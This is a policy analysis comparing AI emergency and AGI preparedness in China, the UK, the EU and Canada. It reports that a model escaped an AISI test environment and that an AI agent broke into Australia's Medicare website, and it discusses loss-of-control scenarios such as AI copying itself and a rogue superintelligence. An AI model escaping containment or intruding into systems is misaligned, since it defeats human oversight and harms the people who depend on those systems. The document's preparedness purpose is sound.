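The Chinese documents deal mostly with accidents and misuse involving AI that already exists. The main exception is a safety framework first issued in 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports the framework's warning that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of AI governance.

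The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it. China's rules for AI agents, issued in May 2026, go further. According to The Standard's version of the same article, they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. China relies on developers' duties, official standards and outside testing, and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies.

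Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to specific protections if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Voluntary promises have not achieved this. Three Chinese companies agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Five of the other 17 signatories had also broken the promise.

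Planning for AGI would have to cover more than runaway models. If a Chinese company announced that it had the equivalent of a million expert programmers, China's emergency plan would not obviously apply, because it covers sudden events that cause or threaten serious social harm. An American company's announcement would fit even less well. The plan does not specify how to verify such a claim, what to tell other governments or how to respond to a rival's breakthrough. China may have secret plans that address these questions, but its public preparations are for AI accidents.

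### The United Kingdom

AISI gives the British government technical staff who can tell ministers what frontier models can do. Most governments lack such staff. But testing also carries risks. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of an AISI test environment, according to The Straits Times. A government that tests dangerous models therefore needs a plan in case one escapes from its computers.

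AISI's findings are most useful if emergency planners act on them. These planners use the National Security Risk Assessment, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact, and the risk register based on it. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the method excludes the most serious AI risks. The assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. It also treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other dangers worse, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

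The two-year limit probably matters more than the minimum likelihood. Suppose a severe AI emergency has a 5% chance of happening in the next five years, or about 1% a year, which is roughly a thousand times the minimum. If assessors thought it could not happen before the third year, they would still leave it out, even though some preparations take more than two years.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, looked further ahead in *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. It describes five possible worlds, including a "Take-off" and a "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues object that it doesn't work out what the government would need to be able to do in them. They compared the five worlds with their own library of AI crises and found that every crisis fitted at least two, although most fitted "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn". Officials who accept the government's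 scenarios therefore have good reason to prepare for such crises.

Britain already has a way to turn scenarios into preparations. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a separate team challenge the results. This kind of assessment tests whether the government could respond to an emergency, so officials don't need to agree on when AGI will arrive. They could add an AI crisis to the next assessment with few extra resources.

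Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, which could probably close a British data center but could not stop a model running in California. AISI temporarily lost access to the newest American models in 2026, which shows how little control Britain has over testing them.

### The European Union

RAND Europe's December 2025 study of Europe and AGI is a proposal from researchers, not an EU plan. It finds that Europe knows too little about frontier AI progress and has little influence over the companies and suppliers that produce advanced AI. It urges the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report" on three questions: how Europe could benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies could prepare for rapid change, and how it could make the world more stable.

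The study recommends that the report have a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing, supported by a small team of experts. The European Council, where national leaders meet, would receive the report at a special event but would not order it. Receiving it there would give the report a better chance of influencing governments, which control Europe's armies, police and intelligence services.

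The study proposes finishing the report within six months, which is ambitious. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, took about a year to write his 2024 report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. After the proposed report, national governments would still have to write, fund and rehearse their plans.

The EU is stronger on law. Its AI Act puts binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Zhang and colleagues describe two parts of the code that would help emergency planners:

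- Companies define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might go beyond the highest level. This would give officials some advance warning, though it depends on the companies' honesty and skill at forecasting.
- Companies report serious incidents quickly. They have two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

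The Act also lets the Commission require a company to restrict a dangerous model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. As with the American export order against Anthropic, the developer could still run the model on its own computers elsewhere.

### The Canadian workshop

About 30 people met in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, for the CIGI workshop described in *AI National Security Scenarios*. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies.

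The organizers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers to produce 30 possible futures for 2030. They chose five, most of them extreme, that they thought governments had neglected.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Wider adoption and stronger cyber defenses |
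| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Dependence on AI that gradually displaces human decision-makers | Coordinated regulation and help with economic disruption |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligent systems under human control | War between their owners | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligent system under human control | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
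| Rogue Superintelligence | One or more superintelligent systems that nobody controls | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

The workshop called for governments to prepare for AGI within five years. The report argues that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plans, so the call is not a forecast. The workshop is also weak evidence about how likely any of its futures is, because the organizers deliberately chose extreme ones.

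None of the five scenarios describes a world that has AGI but not yet superintelligence, because the organizers expected the first to lead almost immediately to the second. The scenarios therefore give officials little help with the first weeks after a company announces its million programmers, when there might still be time to check the claim and delay the model's release.

The Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop, but the report doesn't commit the Canadian government to anything, since its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organizations. Its boldest recommendation is that no one anywhere should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the risk tolerable, a rule Canada could not enforce alone.

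### How the four compare

| Government | Closest thing to a plan | Rehearsals | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A general emergency plan and voluntary guidance for AI services | The plan requires regular drills, but not specifically for AI | Broad within China |
| United Kingdom | General emergency capabilities and a study of AI scenarios | An outside challenge to the 2026 capabilities assessment, not specific to AI | Emergency regulations at home, voluntary testing agreements with American companies |
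| European Union | Risk and reporting rules for companies, and a proposal for an AGI report | Researchers' exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Can remove a model from the European market |
| Canada | A workshop report | The workshop itself | Temporary emergency powers at home |

China has a plan that officials could use in an AI accident. Britain could write one using its existing expertise and general procedures, and the EU has rules that would help trigger one. The Canadian workshop and the RAND Europe study are only research. None of these governments has published a plan for AGI.

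### States without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to inspect or give orders to. Even Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has to deal with an American parent company. A large market like the EU can still make reporting a condition of selling there, although a small country that tried this alone might lose access to the product. Any country with data centers can also decide in advance who may disconnect them and how quickly.

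Governments can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. These models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so a small team testing them could learn fairly soon what the newest systems can probably do. This would be too late to warn of a breakthrough, but early enough to help decide which defenses to build.

*AI National Security Scenarios* suggests that if the leading AI powers won't cooperate, other governments should draft agreements that the United States and China could join later. A third country might be a more acceptable sponsor than either. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, China Daily, a state newspaper, described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA. Still, a draft treaty would achieve little unless both powers accepted inspections.

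Governments can make the most dependable preparations without other countries' consent. Australia learned from an email to a public tip line that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare website, so a contact point that is always staffed and known to every major AI company would be a cheap improvement. Hospitals, banks and power companies can also practice working without AI or outside networks, which would help no matter who had made the dangerous model.
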